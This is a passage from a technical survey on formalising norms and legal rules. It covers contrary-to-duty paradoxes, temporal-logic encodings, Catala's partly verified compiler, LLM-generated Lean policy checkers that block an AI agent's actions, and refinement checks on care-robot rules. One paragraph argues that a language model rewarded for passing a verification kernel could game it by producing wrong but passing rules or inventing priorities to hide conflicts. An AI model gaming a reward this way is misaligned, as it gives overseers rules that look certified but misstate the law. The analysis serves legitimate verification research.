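A compiled rule can be free of contradictions and still mishandle a breach. For example, three robots might each find a resident on the floor. The first calls for help in time, the second misses the deadline but alerts the duty nurse, and the third does neither.

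If a robot passes only when it breaks no clause, the late robot that alerts the nurse fails, just like the robot that does nothing. A robot that calls in time never triggers clause 2, and a robot that doesn't has already failed clause 1, so the same robots pass with or without clause 2. The full policy and the same policy without clause 2 are therefore a separating pair, and no translator can preserve clause 2 if its target is a single set of allowed traces, like the trace properties used to define refinement. A robot that tries only to pass also has no reason to alert the nurse once it is late.

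The rule could instead pass any robot that either calls in time or alerts the nurse afterwards, but this would make calling in time optional, because a robot that missed the deadline and then alerted the nurse would get the same verdict as one that called in time.

The answer set encoding of Chisholm's example has this second problem. Gupta and colleagues drop the duty to go once a fact establishes that Jones, the man in their version, doesn't go, which they compare to what a person would do. If the program leaves open whether he goes, the solver finds two acceptable worlds, one where he goes and tells his neighbours and one where he does neither. If the duty to go is deleted from the program, the same two worlds remain acceptable among those that settle whether Jones goes. The encoding avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't distinguish a Jones who has a duty to go from one who is free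 to stay home.

A verdict with three grades can distinguish all three robots: compliant, in breach but with the follow-up duty met, and in breach with nothing done about it. A separate verdict for each clause also works. The late robot that alerts the nurse fails clause 1 and passes clause 2, while the robot that does nothing fails both. This requires the checker to evaluate clause 2 even after clause 1 has failed.

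Engesser and Ciabattoni instead give each norm a numerical weight and choose the decision whose violations have the smallest total weight. They say this supports contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions. If a missed call has a weight of 10 and a missed alert a weight of 4, the three robots score 0 for no violations, 10 for missing only the call, and 14 for missing both. A robot that is already late therefore scores better if it alerts the nurse.

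But the weights also make three missed alerts worse than one missed call, which the policy doesn't say. The care home might reject any fixed ratio between the two. A ranking of outcomes avoids adding such a ratio but gives less guidance when a robot must choose which rule to break.

### The dispute over temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states. G*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later time, and F*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later time. Engineers widely use the logic to verify hardware and software, which makes it an attractive target language for norms. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it might not be suitable for expressing norms.

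His example is an invented Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy rules. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

If there is no court order, someone who collects personal information and then destroys it is "weakly compliant". Someone who collects it and keeps it is in violation, and so is anyone who collects medical information, whatever they destroy afterwards.

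Governatori translates the Act into four formulas:

- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- C → FA
- G¬A → G¬D
- FA → FD

He defines the operator ⊗ for this purpose. The formula ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true if *A* never happens, or if *A* happens and *B* happens at the same time or later.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same moment, and then destroys the personal information unread. The later destruction makes the first formula true. The second is true because there is no court order. The third is true because *A* does happen, so its condition fails. The fourth is true because *A* and *D* both happen. The organisation therefore satisfies all four formulas, although it had no right to collect the medical information. Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all considered the collection illegal.

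In a published reply, *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) argue that the fault lies in the translation rather than the logic. The formula *C* → F*A* is supposed to mean that a court order permits collection, but it means that someone with a court order will collect the information. A permission to collect and a duty to collect at some point would both become *C* → F*A*. An agency that gets a court order and never uses it does nothing wrong under the permission but violates the formula.

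Alechina and colleagues then sort all possible runs into three classes, using only standard temporal logic:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The organisation that collected medical information without a court order correctly falls into the violating class. Together, the formulas also provide a graded verdict, although each can only be true or false. Alechina and colleagues note that F*B* still has one weakness because it sets no deadline for destroying the information, while a real law would.

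The reply refutes the claim that temporal logic can't express the Act's verdicts. Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation. He chose F for permissions because a permission is the absence of a contrary duty, so if "*A* is forbidden" is G¬*A*, then "*A* is permitted" is its negation, F*A*. He says temporal logic can't model permissions without this choice. He also anticipated that someone could work out which runs are legal and write formulas to match, but he called this useless because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs would always succeed.

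The last part of that objection doesn't apply to the three formulas above. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the Act, so an organisation's conduct can fail to satisfy them. But they did some of the legal reasoning by hand. Section 3 of the Act depends on whether someone is *permitted* to collect personal information. The formulas replace that condition with *C*, because a court order is currently the only source of permission.

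If Parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, section 3 would automatically extend that change to medical information, because it refers to permission. An engineer would have to change the formulas everywhere that *C* appears, and updating only the part about personal information would leave an outdated ban on medical information. The translation preserves every verdict under the current Act but loses the connection between sections that would keep it correct after an amendment.

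The choice of logic matters in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) describe defeasible deontic logics, in which one rule can override another, as natural for norms. But they consider it an open problem to integrate these logics into learning agents effectively and efficiently, whereas temporal logic has already been used successfully to produce agents' policies. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapt a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violations. They report that it handles contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal obligations in case studies. Because their method uses a version of temporal logic for finite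 sequences, the result fits the view that much of the difficulty comes from pass-or-fail verdicts rather than from temporal operators as such.

### Two translators with stated limits

LegalRuleML is a format for recording legal rules that deliberately doesn't specify which logic to interpret them in. TPTP is a standard input format for automated theorem provers. Steen and Fuenmayor built a translation from LegalRuleML to TPTP. It first converts the rules into an intermediate language with operators for obligations, prohibitions, permissions and definitions (rules of the form "X counts as Y"). The user then adds a line that names the target logic, and a tool translates the rules into that logic.

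The line that names the logic can completely change what the rules imply. For Chisholm's four sentences, the prover found a contradiction under standard deontic logic, but Steen and Fuenmayor could draw consistent conclusions under a dyadic one. Choosing the logic is therefore a decision about what the norms mean, even though the line looks like a technical setting.

Steen and Fuenmayor state that the bridge covers only a small fragment of LegalRuleML. It doesn't support suborder lists, LegalRuleML's own construct for contrary-to-duty obligations. In these lists, a later duty applies once someone has broken the earlier ones. The bridge also doesn't yet capture the strength of a norm or its exceptions.

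Two LegalRuleML files could both ban the robot from the bedroom and permit entry after a fall, while only one marks the permission as an exception to the ban. Since the bridge leaves out exceptions, both files produce the same rules. In standard deontic logic, the ban becomes O¬*e* and the permission becomes *f* → ¬O¬*e*, where *e* means entry and *f* means a fall. These rules contradict each other as soon as a resident falls.

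This loss is avoidable. Governatori describes a simple procedure for exceptions that adds "unless the exception applies" to the condition of the general rule. The ban becomes ¬*f* → O¬*e*, which removes the contradiction. Standard deontic logic can therefore express the exception, and a later version of the bridge could preserve it.

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses a language model to translate the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology into SHACL, a language for checking whether a database of linked facts meets given constraints. For example, a duty to pay tuition fees becomes a constraint that every student must have at least one fee payment on record. The pipeline produced 443 rules from 1,663 sentences. It turned 351 of the rules into logical formulas before translating them into SHACL, and translated the other 92 directly from the text.

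Some of the losses are ordinary errors. The model classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, although the pipeline has a separate form for permissions. Exceptions are a deeper problem, such as one policy's provision that the registrar may waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. The pipeline produced 12 labels meaning "rule A overrides rule B" to record such cases, but Kaewsawee and colleagues leave reasoning with these labels to a future component.

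Their account of how the pipeline handles exceptions isn't entirely consistent. They say that it records the override instead of flattening the exception into a true-or-false condition. But in their plans for future work, they describe explicit overrides as an alternative to such flattening, and they mention that later steps don't currently use a data field for exceptions. The statements may refer to different stages of the pipeline.

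Kaewsawee and colleagues also looked for rules that need more than first-order logic and found none among the 443. They present this as a finding about one institution's policies, not as a proof. The finding does not settle whether exceptions need more than first-order logic, because their checklist covered features such as statements about all predicates or all sets, but not rules that override other rules.

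### When an annotation counts as preservation

Suppose a student lacks a prerequisite but has a valid hardship waiver. A SHACL checker ignores labels that aren't part of the SHACL language, including the override label. If the prerequisite was translated into an ordinary constraint, the checker reports a violation with or without the label. It therefore gives the same verdicts for the policy with the waiver and the policy without it, which makes them a separating pair for the running system even though their SHACL files differ by a line. Two translations should therefore count as the same if they give the same verdicts in every situation, even if their text differs.

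One way to test any annotation is to delete it and run the separating situation again. If the verdict doesn't change, the annotation has no effect on that case, and the system has lost the exception even though it is still written in the file.

In the same pipeline, Kaewsawee and colleagues label each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, but the translation also uses this type to set the constraint itself. Obligations require at least one matching fact, prohibitions allow none, and permissions produce only an information-level message. If someone deleted the label, the constraint would still reflect the type.

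For other material, an annotation is enough. The LegalRuleML bridge keeps references to the legal source as annotations that provers ignore. These references aren't supposed to affect any verdict, and a person reading the compiled file can still use them to find the section of the statute.

An override label that the software doesn't use still has some value, because a later component can recover the exception from it. A staff member who sees a violation can also look up the label and decide that the waiver applies. An auditor then needs to know that a person, not the software, enforces the exception.

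Even then, somebody has to define the label. "Rule A overrides rule B" could mean that the waiver cancels the prerequisite completely, or only for the course named in the waiver. The student might also still have to meet the prerequisite later. Two components that interpret the label differently could give different verdicts on a student who has a waiver for one course and enrols in another.

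## Machine-checked proofs about compilers for legal rules

In the university-policy pipeline, override labels recorded the exceptions but did not affect any verdict. Catala, a programming language for statutes, makes the exception a basic construct with an exact meaning. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced the language in *Catala* and proved that one step of its compiler preserves this meaning. They wrote the proof in F*, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step mechanically. They designed Catala for laws that already describe a calculation and leave little to human judgment, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits.

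### How Catala represents exceptions

Merigoux and colleagues' main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home leave the profit out of their taxable income. One paragraph caps the untaxed profit at $250,000, and the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples who file jointly. Every statute they examined, American or French, likewise states a general rule first and exceptions later.

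Catala expresses the pattern with a default term:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- consequence⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. Each one evaluates either to a value, in which case it is valid, or to "empty". There are three possibilities:

- If no exception is valid, the result is the consequence when the condition is true, and "empty" when it is false.
- If exactly one exception is valid, its value is the result, and the program ignores the condition and the consequence.
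- If two or more exceptions are valid, the program stops with a conflict error, even if they give the same value.

An exception can itself be a default term, so exceptions can nest. Clause 1 of the care-robot policy asks whether the robot has a duty to call for help. With *f* for a fall, *r* for a refusal and *k* for a knock to the head, a programmer might write

⟨⟨⟨ | k :- yes⟩ | r :- no⟩ | f :- yes⟩

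This gives the right answer after any fall. But it also requires the robot to call when a resident bumps their head without falling, because an exception does not inherit the condition of the rule it overrides. The innermost condition therefore has to be "*f* and *k*".

If nothing has happened, the term is empty. When an amount of money is empty, the law has a gap, and the program stops as soon as it needs the amount. For yes-or-no questions, Catala adds a default answer of "no", because legal conditions are normally false until something makes them true. This suits clause 1, but a forgotten rule can then produce a wrong "no" instead of an error.

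### From the statute to running code

Slightly simplified, the two paragraphs about the cap look like this in Catala:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The compiler first gathers all the definitions of a variable, however far apart they are in the statute, into one default term. With *A* for the condition on joint returns, the result is

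gain_cap = ⟨⟨ | A :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000⟩

It also sorts the definitions so that each variable comes after those it depends on, and it rejects circular definitions. This intermediate form is called the scope language because it still groups variables into scopes, Catala's units for parts of a law, such as one person's situation or a whole tax return.

The second step turns each scope into an ordinary function. One part of a statute can change a value that another part defines, so the code that calls the function may supply its own cap, which takes priority:

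gain_cap = ⟨supplied | true :- ⟨⟨ | A :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000⟩⟩

If the caller supplies nothing, "supplied" is empty and the earlier term determines the result. The language at this stage is the default calculus, which is a lambda calculus (a minimal language built from functions) with default terms added.

Ordinary programming languages have no default terms, so the third step replaces them. Its target is a lambda calculus with lists, optional values and what programmers also call exceptions: signals that interrupt a calculation until some surrounding code catches them. ("Exception" below always means the legal kind.) Leaving aside the supplied value, the cap becomes roughly

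```
found = process_exceptions [ function () → if A then $500,000

else signal Empty ]
if found has a value, return it; otherwise return $250,000
```

The helper, process_exceptions, calls each function in the list and catches any "empty" signal. It keeps the first value it finds, and a second value triggers a conflict signal that stops the program. For a single seller, the only function in the list signals "empty", so the cap is $250,000. For a qualifying couple, that function returns $500,000.

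If the programmer leaves out the word "exception", the two definitions have equal rank. The compiler accepts the program, which works for single sellers but stops with a conflict for every qualifying couple.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in F* covers the third step and has two parts. The first states that a well-typed program compiles to a well-typed program of the same type. The second concerns behaviour, where the usual step-by-step simulation turned out to be false.

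Write d → d′ for one step of evaluation, →* for any number of steps, and T(d) for the translation of d. The usual simulation diagram requires:

if d → d′, then T(d) →* T(d′)

Suppose the statute had given the couples' cap as $250,000 + $250,000. The default calculus works out the sum inside the list of exceptions:

⟨$250,000 + $250,000 | true :- $250,000⟩ → ⟨$500,000 | true :- $250,000⟩

In the compiled program, the sum is inside a function, and the target language does not calculate anything inside a function until something calls it. The translation of the second term contains a function in which the sum has already been calculated as $500,000. The compiled program can never reach that form, because it calculates the sum only by calling the function, and by then the function is no longer in the list.

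The compiler needs the wrapping because the target language evaluates a list before passing it to the helper. Without the wrapping, an exception that did not apply would send its "empty" signal before the helper could catch it.

Merigoux and colleagues therefore proved a weaker diagram:

if d → d′, then there is a program t such that T(d) →* t and T(d′) →* t

The two compiled programs must eventually reach the same program, though neither has to turn into the other. In the example, each calls its function and gets $500,000. Applying this to every step of the source program shows that if the source reaches a value, the compiled program reaches the translation of that value. The two errors count as values here, so a conflict in the source remains a conflict. Since the compiled program is deterministic, it can produce no other result, so this compilation step can neither weaken nor tighten a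 rule.

The weaker diagram would be worthless on its own. A translator that turned every yes-or-no program into the constant "yes" would satisfy it, because T(d) and T(d′) would already be the same program. Merigoux and colleagues rule out such a translator by inspecting the translation function, which maps every source value to the identical target value. The printed theorem requires only that a value translate to some value, so an auditor has to read the function as well as the theorem.

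The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines of F*, for a translation of about 100 lines. Its length surprised the team, and they did not discover that the usual diagram fails until they were writing the proof. Much of the work went into the helper that counts valid exceptions. *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture* (Krijnen, Swierstra and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of around 100,000 lines and six person-years for CompCert, the far larger verified C compiler.

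### Where the guarantee begins and ends

| Step | Main task | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute to Catala | People interpret the text and write code | No |
| Catala to scope language | Attach exceptions to rules and sort definitions | No |
| Scope language to default calculus | Turn scopes into functions | No |
| Default calculus to lambda calculus | Replace default terms | Yes, for a core of the language |
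| Lambda calculus to OCaml and other languages | Generate usable code | No |

Merigoux and colleagues concentrated their proof on the step they considered most delicate, and they describe the earlier step, which turns scopes into functions, as mundane. The compiler decides which rule each exception overrides before either step. If a bug attached the $500,000 exception to the wrong definition, the proved step would preserve the mistake.

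The core is small. The published target calculus has truth values, functions, lists and optional values, but no money or dates, so it does not cover even the sum in the example above. The translation of default terms probably works the same way whatever values they contain, but the theorem does not address mistakes in rounding an amount or counting days.

The production compiler also runs different code from the version in the proof. F* can export a proved program to OCaml, the language of the compiler, but the team chose not to do this because the proof lacked some language features and adding the production compiler's error messages to it would have been difficult. Instead, they compared the two versions of the translation side by side. This is reasonable for 100 lines, but someone has to repeat the comparison whenever the production version changes.

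The proof doesn't check whether the code matches the statute. If a programmer types $25,000 for the cap, or uses the version of clause 1 that is triggered by any bumped head, the compiler preserves the error. Other choices are harder to judge. Section 121 requires the seller to have lived in the home for "2 years or more", and Catala deliberately has no built-in length for a year. The team wrote 730 days, because a tax regulation defines a year as 365 days for this section. Under a statute that counts calendar years, the same code could be a day short. Placing the code beside the legal text helps a lawyer notice such choices, but it doesn't prove them correct.

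### Priorities fixed in advance

Merigoux and colleagues first based Catala on the general version of prioritized default logic, in which a program can work out while it runs which of several applicable rules takes priority. They found that this made the language "nearly impossible to explain" and the proof very challenging. They also found it unnecessary, because the statutes they studied already fix which rule overrides which. Catala therefore builds the priorities into the structure of the program.

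They conclude that run-time priorities are unnecessary for "Western statutory law", a broad claim given the evidence. Their two main cases both calculate amounts of money. One covers about 15% of Section 121, and the other covers the French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders.

Rules whose ranking depends on the facts would be a harder test. Suppose each resident of the care home decides on admission how to rank privacy, safety and quiet, and the robot has one rule for each concern. Catala can express this if each rule also requires that no other applicable rule ranks higher for that resident. But each rule then has to mention the others, and adding a fourth concern means editing the first three rules. The verdicts are correct, but the code no longer follows the policy clause by clause. The temporal formulas for the invented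 Privacy Act had a similar weakness, since they gave the right verdicts until someone amended the law.

A fair test would let people outside the project choose the statutes, preferably from fields other than tax and benefits. They could count how many rules need such added conditions and how many definitions they have to change after a real amendment. Conflict errors in real cases would also be informative, because some would come from rules the legislator never ranked.

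### What has happened since 2021

Much of the later work concerns individual Catala programs. *Turning Catala into a Proof Platform for the Law* (Delaët, Merigoux and Fromherz, 2021) sets out a plan to prove that a given program never meets a conflict or a gap, whatever the household's circumstances. Such a proof would also let the compiler simplify its code, for example by replacing the counting helper with an ordinary if-then-else when two exceptions can never both be valid. The simpler code would make broader properties of the law easier to prove. Catala's documentation now lists a plugin that generates proof tasks for outside tools.

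Delaët and colleagues want to prove, among other properties, that marginal tax rates never exceed 70%, a limit based on a French constitutional decision of 2012. For a household whose income rises by ΔI, whose tax increases by ΔT and whose benefits decrease by ΔB, they define the marginal rate as (ΔT − ΔB)/ΔI. A household that earns €100 more, pays €40 more tax and loses €40 in benefits keeps only €20, so its rate is 80%, but the formula read literally gives 0%. Delaët and colleagues presumably mean ΔB to be the change in benefits, here −€40, which gives 80%. With this sign error in the specification, a proof could certify a tax system that breaks the limit.

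Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, cite two other advances from the Catala researchers: a 2024 formal treatment of date arithmetic, covering questions such as what "one month after January 31" means, and a 2025 tool that generates test cases.

The compiler's translation has since changed from the one the theorem covers. In Catala's *compile_without_exceptions.ml*, from a later version's source code, a default term produces an optional value instead of sending a signal when it is empty. Catala's *Module Lcalc.Compile_without_exceptions*, a documentation page for version 0.10.0, links the change to older target languages that have no such signals. The new code evaluates the exceptions directly and wraps the condition and the consequence in functions, so the 2021 theorem as it stands doesn't apply to the new code. The usual diagram would probably fail here too, this time because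 of the wrapping.

The introduction to Catala 1.0.0 still refers to the compiler's "partial certification" and calls the compiler "yet unstable". The *catala-formalization* entry on code.gouv.fr, a French index of open-source software, records a separate formalisation in the proof assistant Coq but lists no theorems.

### Checking one run at a time

A compiler that keeps changing is a good candidate for translation validation, which checks the output of each run instead of proving the whole compiler correct. Krijnen and colleagues apply it to the compiler for Plinth, a language for smart contracts, which are programs that control assets on a blockchain. Its developers continue to work in their usual language, while a separate program called a certifier checks the results in Rocq, the current name of Coq. For each pass of the compiler, the certifier has four layers:

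1. A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for a given input. For a pass that replaces names with their definitions, it would allow the compiler to replace "gain_cap" with "$250,000" in some places and leave it in others. Developers can change how the compiler chooses without touching the specification.
2. An interface prints the program before and after the pass and reads both versions into Rocq.
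3. A decision procedure checks the two versions against the specification. A proof guarantees that it accepts a pair exactly when the pair satisfies the specification.
4. Another proof shows that any two programs related by the specification have the same meaning.

Even before the fourth layer is complete, the first three let developers know that the compiler made only the changes its specification describes, though not that those changes are harmless. Krijnen and colleagues have not proved the printer and parser correct, but they keep both simple and test that printing a program and reading it back returns the original.

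A validator for Catala could check the production compiler's actual output, so no one would have to compare two pieces of code by eye. Someone would still have to prove that the accepted translations preserve meaning, a step that took a person-month in 2021. After that, most changes to the compiler's code would not require a new proof, though a change of method, such as the move from signals to optional values, would still need a new specification.

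### When a language model writes the specification

People write the specifications in all of these projects, but *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. The system checks an AI agent's steps against a written policy while the agent works, and can block an action before it changes any records. In the most formal version, a language model reads the policy and produces, for each rule, a specification in the proof assistant Lean, a function that checks the rule, and a proof that the function matches the specification. If the proof fails, the model tries again.

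One of the rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. If the model omits the gift card from the specification, it can write a checking function with the same omission, and Lean will accept the proof that the two match. The formally verified checker will then block the agent from issuing gift card refunds that the policy allows. Matching also doesn't rule out a specification that no refund can satisfy, because a function that always reports a violation would match it.

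Bhat and colleagues therefore leave a person to compare the specification with the policy and to look for impossible or conflicting rules. Because of the proof, that person doesn't have to read the checking functions. For a rule as short as the refund rule, this probably saves little work, since the function and the specification are almost the same. It would save more for rules about long sequences of actions, where efficient code can look very different from the rule it checks.

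The proof also assumes that the facts are correct. The system reads some of them directly from the agent's tool calls, and a small language model extracts others from the user's messages. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 values from messages. But when a value is missing, the checker gives no verdict and the agent carries on, so the system can miss a violation even when the rule is correct.

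On 114 simulated telecom support tasks, the agent scored 32.17% without the Lean checkers and 83.77% with them, close to the 87.70% it achieved with Python checkers that people had validated by hand. This comparison doesn't measure how well the Lean specifications match the policy, because both sets of checkers drew on the agent's recorded mistakes and the individual tasks as well as the policy. With Python checkers based on the policy alone, the agent scored only 42.11%.

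Some of the improvement came from departing from the written policy. The policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2GB. A checker that requires exactly 2GB is stricter than the written rule, because it rejects an agent that adds 1GB, though Bhat and colleagues treat the mismatch as a gap in the policy. A telecom company might prefer the stricter rule, but a benchmark score doesn't authorize anyone to adopt it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to ensure that the checkers catch every violation, especially when a policy contains implicit rules.

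Heydari and Leowald propose having language models translate law into λ_law, an extended version of Catala that adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and operations on dates. A small program, the kernel, checks the types in the translation and uses an automated solver to prove chosen properties for all inputs. They have not yet benchmarked the design.

In Heydari and Leowald's example about German legal deadlines, the kernel proves that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, and that moving a deadline past a weekend or holiday never makes it earlier. A program that mistakenly gave people two months instead of one would pass both checks. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this "specification gap" and agree that the kernel would verify a wrong conclusion from a wrongly encoded rule.

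The 2021 theorem does not cover the new constructs, and the proposed treatment of obligations may bring back Chisholm's paradox. In λ_law, if a situation creates one duty, and the situation together with that duty creates a second, the second duty also holds. Suppose the care home has added the rule "don't alert the nurse if you called in time", and the robot has missed the deadline. The robot had a duty to call in time, and that duty combined with the new rule produces a duty not to alert the nurse, but the missed call produces a duty to alert her. The language needs some way to withdraw the duty not to alert her after a breach, and the proposal doesn't describe one.

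Heydari and Leowald also want to train the language model by rewarding translations that pass the kernel's checks. They argue that a model cannot game this reward in the relevant sense, because the kernel never certifies an invalid result. But a model can still earn the reward for a wrong rule that passes the available tests. A conflict can also reveal that the legislator left two rules unranked, and a model rewarded for avoiding conflicts could hide this by inventing a priority. Heydari and Leowald would also test programs against examples from legal commentaries and translate the programs back into prose to compare with the statute. These checks might expose an invented priority, but only if an example involves both rules or the prose mentions the ranking.

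## Automatic refinement checks on rules for robots

A Catala program calculates a result from the facts of a case, but a care robot has to act in time, so checks on its rules must also cover deadlines and the order of events. For one family of rules, software can do these checks automatically. It compares a model of the robot with the rules and either confirms that the model obeys them or prints a sequence of events in which it breaks them.

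These are SLEEC rules, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Lawyers, ethicists and engineers write them together, so the format stays close to English:

when *trigger* then *response* unless *condition*

The trigger is an event, such as a fall. The response is something the robot must or must not do, usually within a time limit. The condition describes circumstances in which the response no longer applies, and the rule can include a different response for them. Conditions refer to "measures", which are values the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy. One rule can have several "unless" parts.

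Clauses 1 and 2 of the care-robot policy fit into a single rule:

```
when ResidentFalls
then CallHelp within 2 minutes otherwise AlertNurse
unless (refuses and not hitHead)
```

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the version of the language that includes the word "otherwise". The word introduces a fallback that is due once the deadline has passed, and a response without a time limit is due at once. The language can therefore express the duty to alert the nurse, but a robot that misses the deadline and then alerts her fulfils the rule, so calling in time is again optional.

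Clause 3 fits less well because a response can mean "must" or "must not", but not "may". So an engineer can express the permission to enter after a fall only as an "unless" that lifts the ban on entry.

### Four translations

Researchers have translated SLEEC rules into at least four formal languages. The translations differ mainly in how they treat time and rules with several "unless" parts.

The SLEECVAL tool translates the rules into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) describes a system by the events it can perform and their possible orders. Tock-CSP adds an event called "tock", which marks the tick of a clock, so a four-minute limit becomes a limit on the number of ticks. The model checker FDR then explores every state the resulting processes can reach.

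Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, uses first-order logic with quantifiers over relational objects. Each event becomes an object with a numerical time attached, and the formula relates these times. Without the nurse, the fall rule is roughly

∀ fall: ¬(refuses ∧ ¬hitHead) at fall.time ⇒ ∃ call: fall.time ≤ call.time ≤ fall.time + 2

For every fall at which the exception doesn't apply, there must be a call no more than two minutes later.

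Troquard and colleagues' translation into classical logic, which produced the formula for the curtain rule, does not represent time. It also uses separate propositional variables for the duty to do something and the duty not to do it, so the formula can be true when the robot has both duties at once. An engineer who wants to detect such conflicts has to add a condition that the two duties exclude each other.

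*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* builds on that translation. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, turns each rule into part of an abstract state machine, a set of if-then updates that a program applies step by step. When a condition changes, the machine works out the robot's current duties and sends them to the robot's software. It includes any time limit as a parameter of the duty, so the robot's software has to meet it. The team also states which duties exclude each other, such as opening and closing the same door.

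Now take a rule with two "unless" parts:

when C₀ then O₀ unless C₁ then O₁ unless C₂ then O₂

Feng and colleagues group the rule from the left, as ((O₀ unless C₁ then O₁) unless C₂ then O₂), so the robot must do O₂ whenever C₂ is true. Troquard and colleagues group it from the right, so C₂ matters only if C₁ is also true. The two readings differ when C₁ is false and C₂ is true, in which case the robot must do O₂ under the first and O₀ under the second.

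Troquard and colleagues mention the other grouping in a footnote, but both groupings give the same result in their curtain example. The robot opens the curtains both by default and when the user is highly distressed, so O₀ and O₂ are the same act.

| Translation | Time limits | Several "unless" conditions | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tock-CSP | Counted in ticks | The last true one decides | Checking pairs of rules and robot models |
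| First-order logic | Numerical times | The last true one decides | Checking whole rule sets |
| Classical logic | Dropped | Each counts only if all earlier ones hold | Working out a robot's duties |
| Abstract state machine | Passed to the robot with the duty | Each counts only if all earlier ones hold | Enforcement while the robot runs |

The entry on "unless" for tock-CSP follows Calinescu and colleagues' definition of the rule language, under which the outermost true condition decides.

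### Checking a robot that calls too late

Calinescu and colleagues' home robot must call emergency support within 4 minutes of finding the user on the floor. The simplified processes below illustrate how a refinement check on this rule works and are not output from their toolkit. They cover only the case where the user agrees to the call and falls just once before the robot calls.

The rule becomes a process that can produce every allowed run:

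```
RULE    = fall -> WAIT(4) [] call -> RULE [] tock -> RULE
WAIT(n) = call -> RULE [] tock -> WAIT(n-1)    (n above 0)
WAIT(0) = call -> RULE
```

The arrow means "then", and the square brackets separate alternatives. After a fall, WAIT(4) allows four ticks before the call. WAIT(0) allows no tick, so no allowed run contains a fifth tick before the call.

The robot needs a process too. Engineers draw its design in RoboChart, a diagram language, and a tool generates the corresponding tock-CSP process. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The relevant part is

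```
ROBOT    = fetch -> FETCHING [] tock -> ROBOT
FETCHING = fall -> tock -> tock -> tock -> abandon
           -> tock -> tock -> call -> ROBOT
```

The refinement assertion states that the robot can do only what the rule allows:

```
assert RULE [T= ROBOT \ {fetch, abandon}
```

The symbol `[T=` stands for trace refinement, and the backslash hides events that the rule doesn't mention. The checker follows both processes together:

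| Robot's step | Rule process afterwards |
|---|---|
| fall | WAIT(4) |
| three tocks | WAIT(1) |
| abandon (hidden) | WAIT(1) |
| tock | WAIT(0) |
| tock | No matching step |

The assertion fails at the fifth tick. Calinescu and colleagues print a counterexample that shows the same delay and the events around it. The robot announces a meal and starts fetching ingredients, and then the user falls. Three ticks pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before it checks that the user assents and makes the call. An engineer can see from this which task caused the delay.

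The toolkit uses a stronger relation than the one sketched here. Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard notions of conformance don't distinguish the capabilities a robot needs for its mission from those it uses to perceive its surroundings. For example, a rule about high temperatures shouldn't require the robot to have its own thermometer if it can get the temperature elsewhere. Their relation therefore treats measures separately from other events.

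Counting time in ticks also loses some precision. Suppose the clock ticks on every full minute, the user falls one second after a tick, and the robot calls 4 minutes and 58 seconds later. Only four ticks separate the two events, so the model accepts a call that is almost a minute late. With one-second ticks the error would be under a second, but the checker would have to explore many more states.

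Trace refinement also misses a faulty model in which the clock stops after a fall, because that model never produces the fifth tick. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the model always lets time continue.

A successful check applies only to the model. Existing tools can generate the robot's code from a verified RoboChart model, which removes one source of error, but the model is built on the assumption that the camera recognises a fall.

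### Checking the rules against each other

A robot can't conform to rules that contradict each other, so several tools first check whether a rule set is well formed. Calinescu and colleagues give an example with two rules. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes. If a user on the floor doesn't assent, the robot must not call support for the next 4 minutes. If the alarm sounds a minute after such a fall, the deadline for the call passes before the ban ends. One repair they propose is to shorten the ban to 1 minute, which leaves time for the call.

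A translation that doesn't represent time can't show whether this repair works. In classical logic, once an engineer adds the assumption that the robot can't have both duties, a smoke alarm and a fall without assent produce a contradiction both before and after the repair.

SLEECVAL compares rules in pairs, while LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set together. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with three rules about opening curtains. The first requires the robot to signal immediately after a request if the user is dressed. The second requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of a signal. The third requires it to open them within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. The third rule is redundant, but pairwise comparison would miss this because neither of the other rules implies it alone.

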